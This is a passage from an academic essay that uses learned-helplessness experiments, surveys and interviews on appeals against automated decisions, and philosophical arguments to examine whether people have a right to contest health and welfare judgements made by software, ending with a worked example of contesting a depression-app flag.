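In *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, Seligman and Maier (1967) strapped dogs into a hammock and gave them 64 shocks to the hind feet, about 90 seconds apart. Eight dogs could end each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. Another eight, the "yoked" group, received shocks of the same average length, but pressing their panels did nothing. A third group of eight received no shocks at this stage. The next day, every dog went into a two-compartment box, where it could escape a shock from the floor by jumping a shoulder-high barrier.

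Six of the eight yoked dogs failed to escape on at least nine of the ten trials. None of the dogs with working panels and only one of the unshocked dogs failed that often. Since both shocked groups had received the same amount of shock, the shocks alone could not explain the failures. Some of the failing dogs jumped the barrier once or twice, then went back to sitting through the shock even though jumping had ended it. When the researchers tested the six again a week later, five failed on every trial.

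In a second experiment, some dogs learned to jump the barrier before they received inescapable shocks in the hammock. They pressed the useless panels in the hammock more than dogs without that experience, and they still escaped normally afterwards. Dogs that had first received shocks they couldn't end in the box were not protected in this way, so the protection came from having had control rather than from familiarity with the box.

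Hiroto (1974), in *Locus of Control and Learned Helplessness*, ran a milder experiment with 96 psychology students. Two groups heard 30 bursts of a 110-decibel tone, and a recorded voice told both that there was something they could do to stop it. One group had a button that stopped the tone, and the other had a button that did nothing. A third group skipped this stage. All the students then tried to stop the tone by sliding a knob to one side on one trial and to the other side on the next. Students whose button had not worked failed on more than half of the 18 trials, compared with 13% for those whose button had worked and 11% for those who had skipped the first stage.

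The comparison is less well controlled than the one with dogs because Hiroto did not match the amount of noise the two groups heard. Students whose button did nothing heard five seconds of noise per trial, while the others heard an average of 1.4 seconds. Some of the effect could come from the extra noise, although the two groups rated the tone as about equally unpleasant.

Hiroto also told half the students that success with the knob depended on their skill, and the other half that it was a guessing game in which the experimenter controlled the solution. The knob worked the same way for everyone, but students who thought they were guessing moved it in time to prevent the tone on about 3 trials out of 18, compared with 6 for the others. Once a tone had begun, they failed to stop it no more often than the others did. A few sentences can therefore discourage some kinds of effort, and an app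 that describes its result as final may do the same.

The effect also carried over between tasks. Hiroto and Seligman (1975) found that insoluble problems made people worse at escaping noise, and that inescapable noise made them worse at anagrams. They suggested that helplessness might be an induced "trait", which is a large claim to base on laboratory sessions.

The students whose button did nothing had heard that a way out existed, but they could not find it. They were more like a patient who keeps sending in complaints forms that nobody reads than like someone whose app openly refuses corrections.

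### The theory turned round

In 2016 Maier and Seligman reversed their explanation. One reason, as Baratta and colleagues recount, was that the effects in animals usually faded within two or three days, which is odd if the animals had learned something about the world. (The dogs that failed again after a week had already failed in the same box, which may have prolonged the effect.) Maier and Seligman had also assumed that the yoked animals had done the learning, without considering that it might have been the animals with control.

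On the revised account, passivity is the default response to prolonged adversity, and animals have to learn that they have control. In rats, a long series of shocks strongly activates serotonin-releasing cells in the dorsal raphe nucleus, in the brainstem, causing passivity and exaggerated fear. If a rat can end the shocks, circuits in its medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, detect that control and inhibit those cells.

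The best evidence comes from experiments that separated having control from the brain's detection of it. Researchers silenced the medial prefrontal cortex in rats that could stop a shock by turning a wheel. The rats learned to turn the wheel as well as usual, but later behaved like rats that had had no control. When researchers activated the same region in rats that could not stop the shocks, those rats later escaped normally. Having control was therefore neither enough to protect a rat nor strictly necessary. Without such manipulation of the brain, male rats that had control at 35 days old were still protected 56 days later.

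Control did not protect female rats, which turned the wheel as well as males did but relied more on brain circuits for habit. They benefited only when researchers shifted them away from those circuits. Even in males, stress hormones and bodily arousal rose just as much with control as without it, so a wearable that measured arousal would presumably give both groups the same stress score. Baratta and colleagues call their own translation of these findings to human therapy "speculative". *Is Learned Helplessness Learned* (2021), a reply to the revision, gives thought a larger role in human helplessness and proposes experiments in which people first learn that they have control and then lose it. An app that accepted corrections until an update removed the option would put its users in much the same position.

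According to the older theory, a user whose app ignores every correction is harmed by learning that effort is pointless. In the newer theory, she misses an experience of control that might have protected her during a difficult period. A wrong stress score does not amount to prolonged adversity, so it is unlikely to make anyone helpless on its own. Refusing rehabilitation to someone who has been in pain for months might, but the pain and the lost care would probably cause most of the harm.

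The revision also gives more importance to small corrections that visibly work from the start than to an appeal at the end of a long dispute. Nobody knows whether changing a mood label would make someone readier to argue with an insurer a few months later.

### Control in a noisy system

It is immediately clear whether a panel stops a shock, but not whether correcting a sleep app has worked, because the next score also depends on last night's wine, the fit of the strap and any changes the company has made to the software. In *Causal inference and learned helplessness* (2026), Hew and Bramley used an online game with 93 participants to study control under conditions a little more like those of the app.

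Players had to work out how three drifting sliders, X, Y and Z, influenced one another. They could move X or Y, and they earned five points for each time step in which Z stayed inside a shaded band but lost one for every move. During three training rounds, half the players had sliders with weak, erratic links and a lot of added random movement. The researchers also gave some players a wide band, which made points easier to win, and others a narrow one. All the players then had the same strong control in three test rounds.

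Players who had trained with little control made an estimated 4.6 fewer slider moves in the test. Those who had trained with both little control and a narrow band scored no better than if they had left the sliders alone. A wide band, which made success easier, had no detectable effect on how active players were, but it did make them feel more in control. They rated their control at 4.57 on a scale from 0 to 10, against 3.85 for players with the narrow band.

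Feelings of control also didn't match behaviour among players who made many moves during training that had no effect on their score. These players felt less in control, yet they made more moves in the test. Nobody assigned them to make useless moves, so they may simply have been energetic people. Still, a designer who measured only how much control these players felt would have misjudged what they did next.

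Hew and Bramley point out that their low-control condition combined weak links with extra noise, so they can't say which one mattered. The result is also harder to interpret because players lost points for making moves. This gave them a good reason to make fewer moves, and they may just have been slow to notice that the game had changed, though the old theory predicts such slowness too. A 2014 experiment by Teodorescu and Erev found that frequent rewards did more than actual control to prevent helpless behaviour, so the question is still open.

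### From the laboratory to the app

The argument that fixed outputs make people helpless needs every step in the table below. Only the second is true by definition.

| Step | Nearest evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The output is bad enough for long enough | Repeated shocks and loud tones; mixed results from false sleep scores | Direct evidence that a fixed score amounts to prolonged adversity |
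| Nothing the person does can change it | The definition of a fixed output | Nothing, but the person may be able to leave |
| The person comes to expect that acting is useless | Students with a dead button | Direct evidence from people living with a fixed health output |
| The expectation spreads, for example to seeking care | Hiroto and Seligman's noise and anagrams | Direct evidence from health decisions |
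| The effect lasts | Two or three days in most animal work | Direct evidence from people who get a new score every morning |
| A working correction would prevent it | Protection through control in male rats | Direct evidence from a contestable health output |

Many automated judgements differ from Seligman and Maier's experiments in that the person can leave. The dogs could not get out of the hammock, but a man who dislikes his stress score can stop wearing the watch. The analogy is closer for people who can't leave, such as a patient whose insurer scores her calls or a claimant who needs the benefit.

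The third step requires failed attempts to change the label, but many people defer to a machine's reading of their feelings, and some will never try to change it. They may be worse off than frustrated users, but they aren't helpless in the psychologists' sense.

Some evidence about treatment in general bears on whether helplessness spreads to seeking care. *Mediating role of learned helplessness' components*, a study of dialysis patients in Changsha, China, cites findings that helpless patients stick to treatment less well and have more difficulty following advice on diet, water and exercise. The study itself is cross-sectional, so it can't show whether helplessness makes patients neglect themselves or whether very ill patients have correctly noticed that not much they do helps.

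### A survey about machines in government

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, studied a topic closer to automated judgements, though not in health. They recruited 1,201 people in the United Kingdom through an online panel, matched to the population by sex, age and political affiliation, and analysed answers from 1,198. Each person read three short descriptions of how government might work, one each on tax, welfare benefits and assessing risk in bail decisions.

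In some descriptions, officials did the work, slowly and with occasional mistakes. In others, AI did it quickly and cheaply. A third group described the same benefits but added that the state could no longer manage without the AI, that nobody could understand its decisions, or that people could hardly challenge them. In the tax version of the last problem, overworked officials approved the AI's assessments unread, the AI also carried out the first review of any objection, and a citizen had to go to court to reach a human being.

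On a seven-point scale, trust in government averaged 3.21 after people read about human officials and 3.71 after they read about beneficial AI. But the sense of losing control also rose by 0.36 points with beneficial AI, from 4.14. When people read that decisions were hard to challenge, the sense of losing control reached 5.36 and trust fell below its level for human officials. In a pre-test with 301 people, that description made respondents less likely to agree that they could effectively challenge an unfair decision by the state.

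These effects are large but hard to attribute to contestability in particular. The descriptions of dependence and of opacity both raised the sense of lost control to 5.43, slightly higher than the description about challenges did. All three were negative and strongly worded, and the tax version about challenges ended with "a dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". No group read about an AI system with a good appeals process, so the survey can't show that appeals would restore a sense of control.

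Wuttke and colleagues measured attitudes to systems that people had just read about. Nobody in the survey had lost a benefit. The questions were also about the country, for instance whether "we are losing control over the important decisions of government". A person can agree with that and still feel able to contest her own tax bill.

### People who tried to get a decision changed

Interviews show more about how people respond to real decisions. For *Automating Inequality* (2018), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks spoke to families in Indiana after the state had handed much of its welfare administration to software and call centres. One family had received a letter saying that their six-year-old daughter, who had cerebral palsy, would lose her public health insurance for failing to cooperate. They fought the decision with an advocate's help, taking the case to the state capitol, and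 got her insurance back.

The family's need for an advocate fits what Yurrita Semperena (2025) found in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, based on interviews about software that detects illegal holiday rentals. How far people could contest a decision depended on their dealings with officials and third parties as well as on their own determination. In *Contestability For Content Moderation*, Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues (2021) report that participants in workshops on social media moderation also wanted someone to represent them, along with better communication and compassion.

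Other people struggle to appeal. *'Dysfunctional' appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* draws on interviews with users whose accounts the platforms had removed. Transgender users and sex workers in particular met serious barriers when they tried to recover their accounts, and they found the appeals opaque and unfair. Losing an account is a substantial loss for someone who earns a living through it, though a different kind of loss from losing medical care.

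None of this evidence measures helplessness. The interviews document anger, confusion and a lack of power, all of which people can feel while still contesting a judgement. They also probably miss the people most relevant to the theory, because someone who has given up on everything is unlikely to take part in an interview about appeals.

### When the control is only felt

A control might make people feel less helpless even if it does nothing. Vaccaro and colleagues (2018), in *The Illusion of Control*, tested this with controls for a social media feed. People were more satisfied with their feed when they had a control, whether or not it worked. When the feed did not match what they had asked for, they often blamed themselves, even if the control had shuffled the posts at random.

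The placebo effect of control settings may be small. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, tested the effect again with 762 people from a random sample of US households. Their fake slider, which supposedly adjusted the popularity of the posts, raised satisfaction only slightly, and only among people who used it. If health apps are similar, a correction button will reassure only the people who press it.

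If a fake button did relieve helplessness, an app maker could provide that relief for almost nothing, but the wrong label would stay in the user's file and could still reach her doctor. Relief alone therefore can't justify a real right to correction over a fake button, however much moral weight helplessness deserves.

A fake control probably works best where users can't check the result, as with a feed or a stress score, which goes up and down anyway. A fake appeal against a refusal of care is easier to detect, because the care does not arrive. The patient is then in much the same position as Hiroto's students, whose button did nothing.

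Even a real appeal may not make people feel in control. In a large online experiment, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios compared several forms of appeal against content moderation for *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (2020). None improved people's sense of control, or their view of the system's fairness, accountability or trustworthiness, compared with having no appeal. One possible explanation, reflected in the title, is that an appeal form gives people no reason to feel powerful if they think the company will do as it likes. Yurrita Semperena, however, found in a crowdsourced experiment that appeals and explanations improved perceptions of fairness, including the fairness of the procedure. The different settings may explain the conflicting results.

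No trial described so far shows that letting people contest a health output reduces helplessness, so for health software the claim rests on analogy. Hiroto used noise, Hew and Bramley used a game, and the experiments on appeals concerned other kinds of decision. The insomnia trial by Spina and colleagues explained sensor readings to patients but did not test the effect of letting patients change them.

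Seligman and Maier's design would suit a proper test. One group would wear watches whose stress labels changed when they gave a good reason. Each person in a second group would see the same labels as a partner in the first, including any changes, but their own objections would have no effect. A third group would get no labels. Some weeks later, everyone would receive an unrelated result with an obvious mistake, and the researchers would count how many in each group questioned it. The second group is essential because people who can correct unflattering labels end up with better ones, and the better labels, rather than the sense of control, might improve their mood.

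## The moral case for a right to contest

The evidence that contesting a health result makes people less helpless is thin, so a right to contest needs another justification. Jongepier and Keymolen point out in *Explanation and agency* that much research on explainable AI is about how to make algorithms explainable, and far less is about why anyone should be entitled to an explanation. Below are five of the reasons philosophers have given for why people should be able to challenge software's conclusions about them. These reasons don't all lead to the same right.

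Two invented cases help to tell the five apart. In one, hospital software diagnoses a woman with multiple sclerosis. The software is never wrong, but nobody at the hospital will explain the diagnosis, answer questions about it or review it. In the other, a watch wrongly labels a cheerful man "low" one evening, but nobody else sees the label and it disappears overnight.

### Evidence the system lacks

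The simplest argument is about mistakes:

1. Any system that judges people's health will be wrong about some of them.
2. Some of those people have evidence of the mistake that the system lacks.
3. Their evidence can correct the result only if they can present it to someone with the power to change it.
4. Institutions that make judgements about people should take steps to correct their mistakes, in proportion to the harm the mistakes could do.
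5. Therefore, institutions should let people present their evidence, and should change results that prove wrong.

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) gives an example that supports the second premise. A 75-year-old with kidney disease and a history of internal bleeding has a small blood clot in the lung. An imaginary AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners because that worked best for similar patients, but the doctor would rather wait and monitor. The patient is stable and worries about the drugs after bad experiences with them. Pozzi and colleagues note that what patients say about their illness may not fit any category the system can process.

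But a more accurate system might serve patients better than a right to contest its judgements. Bjerring and Busch, cited by Pozzi and colleagues, hold that doctors have an epistemic obligation to follow a superior AI system, though they worry that this conflicts with patient-centred medicine. If doctors should defer to the system, it is hard to see why patients' objections should count for more than doctors' judgement.

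A worked example shows when the objection is right. Suppose 80% of people with a wrong result contest it, and so do 10% of people with a right one. A reviewer corrects 75% of the wrong results they review, but also overturns 10% of the right ones. The table shows what happens to 1,000 people under two systems.

| | System wrong 5% of the time | System wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results before review | 50 | 10 |
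| Wrong results corrected | 30 | 6 |
| Right results spoiled | about 10 | about 10 |
| Wrong results after review | about 30 | about 14 |

The review process that reduces errors with the weaker system increases them with the better one. Let e be the system's error rate, a the share of wrongly judged people who object, and b the share of rightly judged people who object. Let c be the reviewer's chance of correcting a wrong result, and s the chance of spoiling a right one. Review reduces errors only if e·a·c > (1 − e)·b·s. With these figures, review stops reducing errors once the system's error rate falls below about 1.6%.

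The objection therefore gets stronger as systems improve, but it is an objection to careless review. A reviewer who ordered another scan instead of trusting an impression might wrongly overturn only 1% of the correct results, leaving the better system with about 5 errors instead of 14. A patient who can show that the hospital scanned somebody else also has grounds to contest the result, however accurate the system is on average. And accuracy settles less about treatment than about diagnosis. Even if software predicted the odds of bleeding perfectly, the patient with the clot could still help decide which risk is worth taking.

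The first premise is false for the woman with the perfect diagnosis, so the argument does not support a right for her to contest it. But a real hospital could not know that its software was perfect unless it kept looking for mistakes, and patients' objections are one way to find them. The man with the watch has excellent evidence of a mistake, but the mistake does no harm, so a button that deletes the label would be enough.

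### Speaking up for oneself

In Kafka's novel *The Trial*, police officers arrest Josef K. on his thirtieth birthday, and he dies a year later without ever learning the charge. In *The right to explanation*, Vredenburgh argues that part of the horror is that Josef K. can't have a say in the rules, plan his life around them, or get a mistake corrected. Vredenburgh calls the ability to do these things "informed self-advocacy".

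She treats a right as a limit on what powerful decision-makers may do. Such a limit has to protect an important and widespread interest from a real threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and come at a tolerable cost. Her own conclusion is a right to explanation, but the argument extends naturally to contesting:

1. People have a weighty interest in being able to speak up for themselves within institutions that they cannot avoid and that control important goods.
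2. Decisions that they can neither understand nor challenge threaten that interest.
3. Nothing else protects it as well as reasons for the decision together with a way to challenge it.
4. Institutions can provide both at a tolerable cost.
5. Therefore, people have a right to both.

Vredenburgh accepts that the two belong together, since an appeals process is useless to people who don't know whether they should appeal. The first premise also limits who has these obligations. A hospital, an insurer or a welfare office would have them, but the maker of a mood app that anyone can delete probably would not.

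#### Who does the work

If people must exercise a right to contest for themselves, the work falls to someone who may just have had bad news. As Huang and Grote observe, the person subject to a decision has to find the error in it, whereas developers have to show that a model is reliable overall. A person with severe depression may be unable to find the error, and confident, educated people will do it better than others. The information they are given may not help either, and Wasserman Rozen (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, suggested that a right to explanation could sometimes do users more harm than good.

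Vredenburgh gives the example of Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013 but got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm's father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and complained to the federal employment commission. Vredenburgh concludes that most applicants in Behm's position whose fathers were not lawyers would never have complained.

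She proposes free experts and advocates. Before Indiana automated its welfare offices, someone whose letter said "failure to cooperate" could call a caseworker and find out which signature was missing. An expert who sees many cases can also spot patterns that no single applicant could. People seem to want this kind of help. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025), the 21 people interviewed about holiday-rental software wanted help making sense of the decision, support from the city and from others in their position, and a clear account of who was responsible.

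Advocates would reduce the unfairness, but a sick person would still have to find an advocate. Automatic review would be better for refusals of care and other serious decisions, because it wouldn't depend on the patient's energy. Neither measure does much for people who get a falsely reassuring result.

#### What institutions can provide

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that institutions could meet the demand for explanations. Suppose a mortgage applicant learns that her short loan history decided the outcome. To judge whether that was fair, she also needs to know why loan history counted. It may indicate responsible borrowing, or it may only correlate with wealth. With a complex model, nobody may be able to identify the deciding factors, and the model has no reasons of its own for using them. Taylor adds that explaining decisions to this standard would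 mean scrutinising banks, hospitals and schools far more closely than their human staff ever were. She would rather evaluate automated systems by their outcomes, though she concedes it is unclear how well this would protect fairness and autonomy.

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that such a right is usually unnecessary, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what its defenders want. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but think these cases are too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right.

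These are good objections to demanding the full reasons for every decision, but they are weaker against a right to contest, because people can often show that a result is wrong without knowing how the software reached it. Repeated readings with a cuff can refute an estimate of high blood pressure even if nobody can explain the estimate. *The Right to Explanation* gives an example from Australia, where software for detecting welfare fraud assumed that people earned their income evenly across the year, and so produced many false debt notices for people with seasonal or insecure work. Once campaigners publicised the general method, recipients could correct mistakes without a detailed account of their own case.

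Wrong results can also be common. The hypothetical depression app was wrong about 135 of the 215 people it flagged. An explanation of the app's scoring would not have shown who those 135 people were, but a clinical interview might have.

Vredenburgh partly accommodates the institutional objection by asking only for a high-level description of the rules and the reasons for them, and by letting the requirement vary with the stakes. But for high-stakes decisions that impose harms or distribute entitlements, she would rule out opaque procedures that give people no chance to understand how to comply with the rules. That is hard to accept in diagnosis, where an opaque system may find a tumour that other methods miss.

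The woman with the perfect diagnosis has no mistake to correct, but she still needs to plan her life. She needs to ask how the disease may progress, and to tell someone that she drives for a living before anyone chooses a treatment. Under Vredenburgh's argument, she is entitled to answers, though not to a different diagnosis. The man with the watch is entitled to neither, because the stakes are low and he can take the watch off.

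### A hearing, whatever the result

People also seem to value a hearing for its own sake. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. Their views of the police and courts depended more on whether they thought the procedures were fair than on whether they got the outcome they wanted. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), Abiri applies Tyler's work to AI and argues that if people can't follow the reasons for algorithmic decisions or get a real review, they will experience those decisions as arbitrary even when the system works.

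An experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, also published in 1990, tested whether people value a hearing even when it cannot change the result. Students received a target for a scheduling task. Those who could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target thought the procedure fairest. But students who could speak only after the target was final still thought it fairer than did those who could not speak at all.

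The moral argument goes further than these findings:

1. An institution that makes a serious decision about someone without hearing them treats them as raw material, and not as a person to whom it owes an answer.
2. This is disrespectful even if the decision is right.
3. Institutions should not treat people disrespectfully when they could avoid it at a reasonable cost.
4. Therefore, institutions should hear people about serious decisions that concern them.

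Tyler's evidence shows that people care how institutions treat them, but not that they are right to care, so the first two premises need separate support. The scheduling experiment suggests that an institution could abuse this finding by winning goodwill with hearings that never change anything. A sham hearing, like a fake correction button, may please people without giving them the respect that the argument is about.

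Experiments have given mixed results on whether a chance to contest automated decisions makes them seem fairer. In 2023, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues showed 267 people an imaginary loan application that an algorithm had decided. Participants thought the procedure fairer when the applicant could contest the decision, but human oversight made no detectable difference. The forms of appeal that Vaccaro and colleagues tested for content moderation did not make decisions seem fairer. Yurrita and colleagues now warn that processes designed without regard to what people need may fail to give them a sense of voice or influence. Participants in the loan study also had much less at stake than a patient would.

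#### The same standard for doctors

Human doctors don't hold hearings about their diagnoses, so it may seem unfair to demand more of software. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argued similarly about transparency in 2019, saying that algorithms should only have to meet the standard of explanation we accept from people. People cannot observe the brain processes behind their own decisions, and the reasons they offer may be partly reconstructions. Taylor reports a related point from Alex London, that many medical recommendations have strong evidence behind them although nobody can explain them well. She also cites Günther and Kasirzadeh, who would hold automated systems to a higher standard of transparency than people.

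The case for a right to contest does not depend on which side is correct about transparency. A patient who doubts her doctor can ask why he thinks so, point out something he has overlooked, get a second opinion and complain to a regulator. If software takes over the judgement and she loses these options, asking for them back is not a double standard. There is also some reason to be stricter with software, because a fault in a widely sold system can affect patients in every hospital that uses it, while a doctor's bad habits affect only that doctor's patients.

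A hearing on whether the woman has multiple sclerosis would be a sham if nothing she said could help settle the question. The hospital still has to tell her the diagnosis and agree a treatment with her, and she should have a say in both. The man with the watch would find a formal hearing ridiculous. He only needs the app to ask how he feels before it shows him a label.

### Power that nobody can challenge

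The philosopher Philip Pettit asks us to think of a slave whose master happens to be kind. The master lets him do as he likes, but could change his mind tomorrow, so the slave has to stay in his good books. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit argues that the slave is unfree although nobody interferes with him. What he suffers is domination, and its cure is to make power answerable. Applied to automated judgements, the argument runs:

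1. One party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices at will, without having to take account of their interests and opinions.
2. Domination makes people less free even if the powerful party behaves well.
3. An institution has this kind of power if its judgements settle what care people get and nobody can make it answer for them.
4. People reduce that power when they can challenge its judgements before someone independent.
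5. Therefore, people should be able to challenge them in this way.

A hospital or insurer that acts on the software's output may dominate people, though the software itself doesn't, because it has no will to impose. Voluntary generosity is not enough for Pettit, since a company that reconsiders results out of kindness can stop whenever it likes. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan make a similar point about explanations in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019). They argue that a business that chooses which facts to disclose keeps the person it is judging at its mercy, which is at best "beneficent paternalism". For much the same reason, Vredenburgh wants people to be able to claim explanations rather than rely on decision-makers' discretion.

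#### Audits and complaints

Individual complaints may be a weak way to restrain powerful institutions. A regulator who can test a model on thousands of cases and fine its maker will probably achieve more than a thousand patients complaining separately. Taylor's preference for judging systems by outcomes gives some support to this view. Pettit himself wants courts, ombudsmen and a watchful public as well as individual challenges.

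Some mistakes show up only when many people are compared, as with the depressed men the voice tool missed. But an audit won't correct the false label in one patient's file, and auditors have to know where to look, which they can learn from complaints. Vredenburgh would have advocates collect reports from people who keep meeting the same obstacle, so that the pattern can be seen.

Suárez-Ferreira, Slavkovik and Casillas, in *Am I Being Treated Fairly*, combine the two methods. In their scheme, a person argues against a decision and receives a justification in reply. If the exchange exposes discrimination, or the person doubts that the justification is legitimate, they can ask a regulator for an audit. A government that could fund only one of the two methods would probably prevent more errors by funding audits. But each patient would then have to hope that the regulator took an interest in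 cases like hers, which is the sort of dependence Pettit objects to.

If the hospital can start treatment or report the woman to the driving authority whatever she says, it dominates her even though her diagnosis is correct, just as the master dominated the slave even though he was kind. If she can take the diagnosis to another doctor or ignore it, the hospital has much less power over her. Nobody dominates the man with the watch, because he can stop wearing it, but that would change if his employer made him wear it.

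### Being believed

In July 2020, an American hospital discharged a woman named Kathryn while she was still unwell. A member of staff had told her that she might not know "how high some risk scores are" in her chart. The scores came from NarxCare, software that estimates a patient's risk of misusing opioids. Kathryn had never misused drugs, but saying so did not change the outcome, and pharmacies also turned her away. Maia Szalavitz, who reported the case for *Wired* in 2021, found that the likely cause was strong drugs that vets had prescribed for Kathryn's dogs in her name.

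Pozzi (2023), in *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, argues that Kathryn suffered a second wrong besides losing care. Pozzi takes the idea from Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), which describes how people can be wronged as knowers, that is, as people who have information to give. Fricker's central case is a listener who gives a speaker too little credibility because of a prejudice about the kind of person she is. Pozzi's version can be put like this:

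1. To give someone's word less credibility than it deserves, for a bad reason, wrongs them as a knower.
2. A clinician does this when she discounts a patient's account because of a score that is poor evidence about that patient.
3. Patients cannot regain their credibility unless they can get someone to examine the score as well as their account.
4. Therefore, patients should be able to have both examined.

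There is good reason to think opioid risk scores can be poor evidence about individuals. *Automated opioid risk scores* (Pozzi 2023) lists some of the factors that raise them, including how far a patient travels to a doctor or pharmacy and how many doctors she sees. People in the countryside travel further, and people with serious illnesses see more specialists. Criminal history also counts, which puts heavily policed minorities at a disadvantage. The company that produces these scores does not publish its method, so outsiders can't validate them. A different score, which Epic builds into its health records software, did badly in its first external evaluation, according to Filter's *Primary Care “Opioid Risk Scores” Poorly Predict Individual OD Risk*.

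NarxCare's maker says the scores should aid medical decisions, not replace them. But Pozzi cites a study in which clinicians reported declining to prescribe to new patients with worrying profiles, except for acute conditions they could verify. Chronic pain is hard to verify, so people who have it depend most on a doctor who believes them.

#### When less belief is deserved

Hummel (2026), in *Privilege Under Review*, replies that discounting what a patient says is not always unjust. He borrows an example from Morten Byskov: airline passengers have a deep interest in a safe flight, but ignoring their views on how to fly the plane does them no injustice. If a well-validated system is more reliable than the patient on some question, her answer may deserve little credibility. Hummel also points out that Fricker's account requires prejudice. Doctors who trust a screen too readily are making a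 mistake, but it may not come from prejudice, and few studies have checked what leads clinicians to disbelieve patients. He argues that other values could even outweigh epistemic justice in some cases.

Pozzi agrees that doctors need not take every patient at their word and may disregard what a patient says if they have valid reasons. Burns, in *The epistemic virtues of harnessing rigorous machine learning systems in ethically-sensitive domains*, says the prescriber must balance the patient's credibility against the score. That is a fair description of a good consultation, but the prescriber can only do it if she has some idea how reliable the score is, and nobody outside the company could tell Kathryn's doctors that.

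Hummel is probably right that one case is not enough evidence of "testimonial injustice" in Fricker's strict sense. Kathryn still has a complaint, because her doctors had no good reason to prefer a secret formula to her account. Hummel's demand for evidence also supports a second look at the score, since deciding how much credibility a patient deserves requires someone to compare what she says with what the score is based on.

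Human doctors disbelieve patients too. Pozzi cites research showing that clinicians often underestimate women's pain, and undertreat Black patients because of false beliefs about how much pain they can bear. A low risk score might even protect a patient from a suspicious doctor. Pozzi responds that colleagues can, at least in principle, notice and correct one doctor's prejudice, but a single physician can do little about a score that has become part of the institution's routine. BMJ's *How much credibility does my testimony deserve* (2023) gives three reasons against judging patients' credibility by their scores. Such harm can spread on a large scale, doctors tend to over-trust automated output, and spurious correlations misclassify people.

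A doctor who accepts the perfect diagnosis over the woman's "I'm sure I don't have it" does not wrong her, because the software's evidence about her nervous system is better than hers. He would wrong her if he also ignored what she said about her exhaustion. The man with the mood label has better evidence than the app, because he knows he is cheerful. But nobody has disbelieved him, since nobody else has seen the label. If the app sent the label to his doctor and she believed it over him, he would have the same complaint as Kathryn.

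### Being heard, being corrected and refusing

The arguments from agency, fair procedure and being believed all support a right to be heard. People would have this right even if automated judgements were always correct, because they would still have questions to ask and plans to make. The right requires someone to listen and give a real answer, but it does not entitle anyone to a different result. It is strongest against institutions that people cannot avoid, but would be excessive for a label that disappears overnight.

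A right to correction rests mainly on the argument from error, so it depends on the result being wrong and on someone having evidence of that. Vredenburgh's argument strengthens the right when a mistake affects something important, such as a benefit or a course of treatment. The argument from being believed strengthens it when the person's own word is the best evidence. The man with the watch can therefore have his label removed on his word alone. The woman with the perfect diagnosis has no claim to have hers changed, because it isn't wrong.

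The right to refuse rests mainly on non-domination and partly on agency. The argument from error gives it very little support, and may count against it, since a patient who refuses an accurate test loses useful information. Medical ethics already lets competent adults decline treatment, so the woman can turn down the drugs however accurate her diagnosis is. Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm have defended a larger claim, that patients may refuse to let software diagnose them at all. This claim is more plausible when a human doctor could make the diagnosis nearly as well, and when the patient would bear most of the harm from a worse one.

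The hardest claim to defend is that nobody else may act on the result, because other people could be at risk. A bus driver with epilepsy may refuse his tablets, but he can't insist that his employer let him keep driving.

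## What counts as a reason to overturn a result

A right to correction is of little use without evidence that the result is wrong, and some kinds of evidence are much better than others. Suppose an app uses watch and phone data to estimate each user's chance of being depressed, and flags anyone who scores above 0.5. It gives Ruth 0.62, and she objects for three reasons. Her watch spent several nights on the bedside table, which the app recorded as nights without sleep, and correcting those records lowers her score to 0.41. A clinician has interviewed her and found no depression. The company also trained ten equally accurate models, and four of them would not have flagged her.

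### Two ways for a flag to be wrong

The symbols that Freiesleben and colleagues use for loans and exam cheating fit Ruth's dispute as follows.

| Symbol | Meaning | In Ruth's case |
|---|---|---|
| y | The true state | 1 if she is depressed, 0 if not |
| x | Her true features | How she actually slept and moved |
| x̃ | Her recorded features | The record with the false sleepless nights |
| p(x) | The actual probability of depression given her true features | Unknown |
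| p̂(x̃) | The model's estimate from the record | 0.62 |
| τ | The threshold for a flag | 0.5 |

Let d̂(x̃) be the app's actual decision and d(x) the decision that Ruth's true features warrant. Ruth can contest the flag on normative grounds if she isn't depressed, so that d̂(x̃) ≠ y. She can contest it on epistemic grounds if d̂(x̃) ≠ d(x), because depression is too rare among people with her true features for the app's own rule to flag them. But nobody can look up that rate, p(x), and even a clinician can only estimate y, whether she is depressed, so Ruth has to make her case indirectly.

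### Wrong data

Ruth's objection about the nights on the bedside table is strong because the company can hardly reject it without rejecting its own model. The model produces 0.62 from the faulty record and 0.41 from the correct one. Freiesleben and colleagues state the argument as a theorem, which assumes that the model decides correctly whenever its inputs are correct. If a person proves that her true features are x rather than x̃, and the model gives a different decision for x, then the original decision is epistemically contestable. The assumption is generous to the model, but a company that denied it would be admitting that its flags are unreliable even with good data.

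To raise this objection, Ruth needs to see what the app recorded for each night, and someone has to rerun the model with the corrections. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend "what-if" access, which would let her try a limited number of alternative inputs herself. She also needs proof that the watch was off her wrist, such as a gap in the pulse record. Because the theorem requires her true features, she can't correct only the errors that count against her. If her son wore the watch on some long walks, the company should remove those too, and her score may go back up.

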